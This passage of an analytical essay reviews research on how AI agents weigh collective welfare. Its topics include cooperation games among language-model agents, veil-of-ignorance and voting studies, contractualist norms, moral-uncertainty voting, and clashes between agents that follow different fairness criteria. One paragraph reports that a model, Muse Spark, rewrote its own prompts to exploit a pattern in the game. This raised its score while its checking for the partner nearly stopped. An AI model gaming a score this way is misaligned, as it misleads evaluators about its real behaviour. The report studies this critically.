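Small changes to instructions and incentives greatly increased output. Replacing the general goal with three explicit steps (request what you need, send what others request, submit when ready) doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Clear procedures had also helped teams in which each user had a separate agent. Giving the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task raised o3's output from 17% to about 49% of the maximum. An agent already maximising the group's total would not have needed the bonus.

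### When helping has a price

Sharing is a harder test when the helper has to give something up. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), two agents each choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must pay a fee of 0.10 and give up a local job worth 0.35. It can then post a warning. Each agent gets 0.15 for making the right final choice and another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

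If both agents check for each other, each gets 0.65 minus the fee. If neither does, each gets 0.35 from the local job and then normally picks the unsafe option, which looks best. So mutual checking is better for the pair if the fee is below 0.30. But an agent whose partner checks can take the local job and still benefit from the warning, for a total of 0.50. This is more than it would get by also checking if the fee is above 0.15, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the fee is between 0.15 and 0.30.

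At the standard fee of 0.10, GPT-5.6 Sol checked every time and both agents always chose correctly. The success rate was 78% for Claude Opus 4.8, 22% for Muse Spark 1.1 and 0% for Fable 5. More than half of the outputs of the last two broke the game's format rules, so unwillingness to help does not explain all their failures. Still, Fable 5 checked in only 27% of cases and usually took the local reward.

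Sol's success at that fee could come from self-interest, since an agent whose partner checks also does better for itself by checking. At the higher fees of 0.20 and 0.25, an agent could gain by leaving the work to its partner, but Sol still checked in 78% and 80% of cases. It checked in 70% at 0.30 and only 4% at 0.40. An agent that maximised the pair's total would behave in roughly the same way.

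A second experiment points the other way. Malenfant scripted the partner so that the pair succeeded if and only if the tested agent checked. Success was worth 1 to the pair, and the agent received a fraction $\alpha$ of it. Checking therefore raised the agent's own payoff only if

$$\alpha > 0.35 + \text{fee},$$

although it was better for the pair whenever the right-hand side was below 1. With a fee of 0.10, for example, an agent with a 40% share loses 0.05 by checking while the pair gains 0.55. Sol never checked when its share was just below the threshold and always checked when it was just above. Fable 5 checked in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Opus 4.8 in 46%. All three models had answered questions about the payoffs correctly. Since the agent's assigned objective was its own payoff, Sol was following instructions, whereas the explanations from Fable 5 and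 Opus 4.8 sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

So Sol's choices look utilitarian in the first experiment and egoistic in the second, while Fable 5's are nearly the reverse. Either experiment alone would have misled readers about what these models maximise.

A high team score can be misleading. Malenfant let models revise their own prompts to improve the score, and Muse Spark's success rate rose from 22% to 100% while its checking fell from 51% to almost nothing. The revised prompts relied on a pattern in the game where the option with the highest visible value was the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero.

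### Advice in high-stakes games

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of situations. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each based on one of six two-player games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. A model reads each side's story separately and recommends an action to that side. The 15 models tested reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of the scenarios.

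Cobben and colleagues call this figure utilitarian accuracy, but it would be almost the same under other criteria. Maximising the sum, the lowest payoff or the product (measured from each player's worst result) leads to the same outcome in 90% of the scenarios. All the exceptions are games of Chicken, in which each side wants to press ahead if the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. In a third of the Chicken scenarios, the total is the same whether one side gives way or both do, while maximin and the product favour both giving way. Only 6% of the Chicken scenarios, or about 23, have a higher total when just one side gives way. None of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas has a higher total under exploitation than under cooperation. A high score is therefore evidence of concern for the joint result, but it barely helps to identify which criterion a model follows.

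These are the percentages for some of the models:

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 70 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 87 | 84 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 31 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 79 | 31 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 20 | 35 |
| Average of all 15 | 47 | 77 | 57 | 61 |

Some failures don't reflect a model's values. In Battle of the Sexes, two players who can't communicate want to choose the same option but disagree about which. The models chose the same option in 47% of these scenarios, slightly below the 50% expected from coin tosses. Caring about the total doesn't determine which player should give way, as was also the case with the nine agents that shared a set of jobs.

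The Prisoner's Dilemma results seem to reflect how models weigh the two sides, but they also depend on how the problem is presented. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, both sides defected in 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. One would expect the opposite from an agent that adds up payoffs, since the numbers make the addition trivial. Much of the cooperation evidently came from the stories, which involved details such as weapons and patients, and some models stopped cooperating once the problem looked like an exercise in game theory.

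The researchers also changed the rules of the games for six models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 31 percentage points. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points, and in Chicken they increased collisions from 6% to 38%. Models often recommended pressing ahead when told that the other side would give way, which is reasonable advice for one side but leads to a collision if both sides follow it.

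## Choosing a criterion when people and agents disagree

A developer who tells an agent to maximise the group's revenue has chosen the agent's criterion, but the people affected may want a different one. People who disagree about the criterion may still agree on how to choose one. AI researchers have explored four procedures: choosing behind a veil of ignorance, voting, negotiating norms, and dividing an agent's decisions among rival moral theories.

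### Choosing without knowing one's position

Researchers can put real people behind a simple version of Rawls's thought experiment, the veil of ignorance. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. The group's four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant would add to some of the harvests.

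The participant chose the assistant's principle, which was either to collect as many trees as possible by helping the players in the dense fields or to help the players who started out most disadvantaged. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and the others learned it only afterwards. The other three players were really bots.

The table shows how many times higher the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were behind the veil.

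| Study | Participants analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2. Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3. Real-time game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
| 4. Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5. Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No clear effect |

The second and third studies give the most reliable estimates because they were large and preregistered. If half of the people who knew their field chose to help the disadvantaged, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did so.

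Harsanyi predicted that people behind the veil would maximise the total. Since the researchers assigned fields at random, maximising the total would also have given each participant the higher expected bonus. Most of those behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged anyway. The harvesting bonus was at most £1.50, so the diminishing value of money can hardly explain their choice.

Weidinger and colleagues attribute people's choices to fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in what they chose, compared with 6.5% for their attitude to risk. This comparison somewhat overstates the role of fairness relative to risk, because someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally describe the choice as fair.

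Afterwards, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would have lost by that principle in their new field. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen to maximise the total and would now have lost by it, the figures were 29% and 33% respectively. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping to their choice.

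The main objection to this procedure is that its result depends on how the options are presented. In the fifth study, participants saw bar charts of the outcomes without any description of the principles, and the effect of the veil was no longer clear. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need to see principles in words to reason about them morally. The word "disadvantaged" in the written principles may also have influenced participants' choices.

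Because the studies offered only two options, they can't distinguish support for maximin from support for a milder priority or a welfare floor. Earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, found support for maximising above a floor. The title of a 2019 paper by Huang, Greene and Bazerman, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, suggests support for maximising total benefit instead. The veil removes one source of bias, but people behind it may still choose differently from one problem to the next.

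### Letting the players vote

Another approach is to let people try different rules and vote on them. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a program to design a rule that would win such votes. In each round of their game, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. One player always received 10 coins per round, and the other three all received the same number, between 2 and 10.

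Suppose the richest player gets 10 coins and puts in 5, while the others get 2 each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three standard rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Richest player | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

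Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they put in, so contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule rewards contributing but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player in this example puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5, so they have little reason to keep contributing.

Training a program against thousands of live players would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier games. These virtual players voted for whichever rule paid them more relative to the coins they started with. The program then used reinforcement learning to search for a rule that would win their votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other standard rules in simulation. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new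 people and used the data to improve the virtual players.

The rule that emerged is a stricter form of liberal egalitarianism. It pays players roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but a player who contributes less than about half gets almost nothing back. It therefore favours players who started with little and punishes free riders, including poor ones.

New groups played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted. The trained rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against the libertarian rule and about 54% against the liberal egalitarian one. In the two most unequal conditions, it got 47% against the liberal egalitarian rule, a shortfall from half that could easily be chance. The researchers also gave 61 former players up to an hour's training and paid them £2 per vote to divide the fund themselves. The trained rule won 63% of the votes against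 them.

These votes are limited evidence of people's moral principles, because the best predictor of a vote was which rule the voter thought would make them personally better off. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the usual objection that a majority can vote to exploit a minority, but they consider it less serious here because the poorer players outnumber the rich one.

The power to stop contributing probably protected the rich player. The researchers trained another rule on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. Under unequal endowments, it paid out mostly to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone ended up worse off, and the original rule beat it with 57% of the votes. A minority with nothing to withhold has no such protection in a vote. Koster and colleagues suggest adding constraints that protect minorities, but somebody has to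 choose those constraints before the vote.

Somebody also has to choose which options go to a vote. If a group of three or more divides a fixed sum by majority vote, every division loses to another that takes from one member and shares the proceeds among the rest, so majority preferences can cycle. Koster and colleagues found no such cycles in their simulated tournament, but the tournament covered only a limited family of rules.

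### Norms that people could accept

Contractualists would look for norms that everyone affected could accept, rather than a single ranking of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this to AI systems, with different norms for different roles. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. People can agree on such norms even if they disagree about what makes a life go well.

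They also argue on practical grounds that finding the policy that best satisfies everyone's combined preferences is computationally intractable, and that no company or government has an incentive to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially. They add that trying to build one would concentrate a dangerous amount of power, and that developers need less benevolence to adopt norms agreed for each role, because each party can expect to benefit.

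Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, puts more weight on justification and would align AI systems with principles that come out of a fair process. He developed this argument with Geoff Keeling in a paper of the same title. Developers often say instead that AI should follow human intentions, or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel objects that neither formula gives enough guidance when several parties are involved, or takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects.

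Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto over a language model reproducing their stories, even if most users would enjoy it. Suppose 100 users would gain 1 each from a story and its author would lose 30. An agent that maximises the sum would reproduce it, for a net gain of 70. With a veto, the author can refuse or license the story for a fee. At 0.50 per user, the author ends up 20 ahead and each user 0.50 ahead. The total gain is still 70, but nobody loses. The two approaches conflict only when such payments are impractical. Maximising the sum then means copying the story, while a contractualist can say that the author has good reason to reject this.

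A utilitarian can reply that following negotiated norms may be the best way to maximise total welfare, since agents that calculate for themselves make mistakes and provoke conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI system's decision procedure can differ from the standard by which we judge it, and that one might defend contractualist norms by their consequences, as Parfit did. They answer that agreement is appealing because it doesn't require a universal account of which consequences are better. That is an advantage among people who disagree, but it doesn't show that the utilitarian is wrong about why the norms are good.

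The other reply is that agreement leaves too many options open. In the copyright example, any fee between 0.30 and 1 benefits everyone. The fee is 0.65 if the users bargain as one party and both sides gain equally, but about 0.31 if all 101 people gain equally. Everyone could accept the norm "License the story on fair terms", but an agent that has to set the fee needs something more precise. Bargaining theorists have several impartial rules for this, including equalising gains and maximising the product of gains, so the parties would still have to settle which criterion to use when they negotiate.

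Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider what to do when people don't agree. Where an AI system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own. Elsewhere, a system could follow norms that people *would* agree on. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that impartial deliberation could identify such norms and also guide a system's own moral reasoning. But someone has to predict what people would agree on, and those the predicted agreement disadvantages may dispute it. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that present methods, including training on human feedback or on a written constitution, don't make controversial outputs well justified or politically legitimate. Contractualists can accept this criticism, since they want better institutions as well as better training, but accepting it leaves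 developers without a procedure they can use now.

### Dividing one agent's decisions among theories

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right can build the uncertainty into the agent. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct. The simplest method is to multiply each theory's score for an option by that theory's credence and add up the results.

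The theories' scores have no common scale, which makes them difficult to combine. Suppose an agent gives a credence of one half each to maximising the sum and maximin, and must choose among A (12, 10, 1), B (10, 7, 3) and C (5, 5, 5). If the utilitarian theory scores outcomes by their totals (23, 20 and 15), the agent chooses A, with an expected score of 12, over B (11.5) and C (10). If it scores them by their averages (7.7, 6.7 and 5), the agent chooses C, with an expected score of 5, over B (4.8) and A (4.3). The decision changes even though totals and averages express the same moral view here.

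Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want a theory's influence to depend on the agent's credence in it, not on the size of the values it assigns to outcomes. Their first method, Nash voting (which is unrelated to Nash welfare), trains a separate learner to represent each theory. Each learner has the same budget of votes to use across a series of decisions, and the agent weights those votes by its credence in the learner's theory.

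They tested this on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent intervenes. In the basic version, the agent can divert it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. With only one decision, each learner puts all its votes on the option it ranks highest, so the theory with more credence always wins, whether $X$ is 2 or much larger. When the agent faced two such problems in a row, the learners sometimes saved votes for higher stakes.

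Nash voting also fails to find compromises. In another version, the agent has three options, which the theories score as follows:

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | $-X$ | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best option for both theories when $X$ is large, but Nash voting almost never chose it.

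The second method, variance voting, rescales each theory's scores to have the same average spread across the situations the agent meets, then adds them up, weighted by the agent's credence in each theory. A theory has more influence when the stakes are unusually high by that theory's scores, and the agent does choose the compromise in the trolley problem. If an agent with equal credence in the sum and maximin only ever faces options A, B and C, it chooses B, which neither theory ranks last.

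However, an option that neither theory would choose can change the result, as it can when payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1. The next table adds D (3, 3, 3), which is no better than B for anyone.

| Options available | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −0.06 | 0.10 | −0.04 | – | B |
| A, B, C, D | −0.12 | 0.31 | 0.54 | −0.73 | C |

D has a very low total payoff, so including it widens the spread of the utilitarian scores, and rescaling then shrinks the differences among A, B and C. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect when they added a "doomsday" button to the trolley problem. Pressing the button was so bad by the utilitarian theory that the theory lost influence over all other choices, and the agent more often did nothing. Removing obviously bad options first would fix both examples, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this works in complicated cases. By Arrow's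 theorem, any deterministic method that gives no theory complete control and respects unanimous preferences must have some defect of this kind.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest basing the credences on the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people concerned. A survey would turn moral uncertainty into something close to a vote, and it would confuse a theory's popularity with its probability of being right. Using credences still has an advantage over choosing one theory outright, because the designer can train the agent on many possible credences and change them later without retraining it.

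### When agents follow different criteria

Each of these procedures could give one agent a reasonable criterion, but separate developers may arrive at different criteria. Suppose two agents must agree on payoffs of either (6, 2) or (3, 3), and both players get nothing if they fail to agree. The first agent maximises the sum and the second follows maximin.

| Outcome | Sum | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|
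| (6, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 3 |
| No agreement: (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

If both insist on their favourite, they get (0, 0), which each ranks last. This can happen even if neither is stubborn. Suppose they choose at the same time, and each thinks the other is equally likely to pick either outcome. The first expects a sum of 4 from picking (6, 2) and 3 from picking (3, 3). The second expects a minimum of 1 from (6, 2) and 1.5 from (3, 3). Each therefore picks its favourite, and they get (0, 0). Two agents that both maximised the sum, or both maximised the minimum, would pick the same outcome.

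Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They point out that researchers mostly test cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. The simplest game they offer as an alternative has the same structure as the one above, with outcomes of (4, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 0).

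Their agents used a form of tit for tat. Each agent learned a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen criterion, and a punishment for partners that depart from it. One criterion was the sum of payoffs, and the other was the sum minus a penalty for inequality. Agents from separate training runs cooperated well in the ordinary social dilemmas. In the games with several ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse with separately trained partners that shared their criterion, and much worse with partners that used the other.

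In a more complicated game, disagreement over the criterion can lead to punishment. Two players move around a grid collecting coins. They must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and it benefits one of them more. A disagreement coin can be collected only by the player of the matching colour. Total payoff is highest if the players always go for the cooperation coin, but an inequality-averse criterion favours the disadvantaged player sometimes taking a disagreement coin. An agent that maximises total payoff may treat this as cheating and retaliate, even though the other agent is following an impartial principle.

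Stastny and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of acceptable criteria. If its partner seems to be following another criterion in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set instead of retaliating. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the criteria.

Each pair's score in the coin game was its best result under either criterion, with 1 as the maximum. When one agent accepted only the sum and the other only the inequality-averse criterion, the pair scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.91 when the first agent was flexible and to 0.69 when the second was. With the roles reversed, however, the two inflexible agents scored 0.92. This is probably because the disadvantaged player was then maximising the sum, so it never took the coins that would have provoked a conflict. If so, disagreement is most damaging when each agent's principle happens to favour its own player.

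That is also when we have most reason to doubt an agent's motives. In the game with (6, 2) and (3, 3), a selfish first player would demand (6, 2), just as a sincere utilitarian would, and a selfish second player would demand (3, 3), just as a sincere follower of maximin would.

Flexible agents are easy to exploit, as Stastny and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that two flexible agents reach (6, 2) half the time and (3, 3) half the time, and that a flexible agent always accepts a stubborn one's choice. If the other agent is flexible, a designer who cares about the sum gets 8 from a stubborn agent and 7 from a flexible one. If the other agent is stubborn, the designer gets 6 from a flexible agent and 0 from a stubborn one. For a designer who cares about the lowest payoff, the corresponding values are 3, 2.5, 2 and 0. Choosing how flexible to make an agent is therefore a game of Chicken between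 the designers, and both may build stubborn agents and get 0 even if they mean well.

Clever training cannot remove the trade-off either. Suppose the second agent enforces (3, 3) so well that the first player could not gain by departing from it. The first player then gets at most 3, whatever policy its agent follows. If the first agent enforces (6, 2) equally well, the second player gets at most 2. When two agents that nobody can exploit meet in this way, their players therefore get at most 3 and 2, and may get much less.

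The experiments assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs, which makes it far easier to tell whether the other agent is following a different principle or cheating. Real companies would have reasons to hide or misstate their payoffs.

Later work, such as Kumar and colleagues' search for constitutions, has tried to avoid the clash by giving all the agents the same rules. Each rule has an explicit priority, so it is clear which to follow when two conflict. Claude Opus 4.5, given the researchers' method for scoring the group, wrote a constitution that got only about 60% of the score of the best one the search found. But the researchers controlled all six agents and chose the weights in the group score. Competing companies would first have to agree on how to control their agents and what weights to use.

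The designers might find it easier to agree in advance on what their agents should do when their criteria conflict. A shared, fair coin toss between (6, 2) and (3, 3) gives expected payoffs of 4.5 and 2.5, which both the utilitarian and the maximin designer prefer to no agreement. The utilitarian would rather weight the coin towards (6, 2) and the maximin designer towards (3, 3), so they could also fail to agree on the odds. Even odds are at least an obvious compromise.
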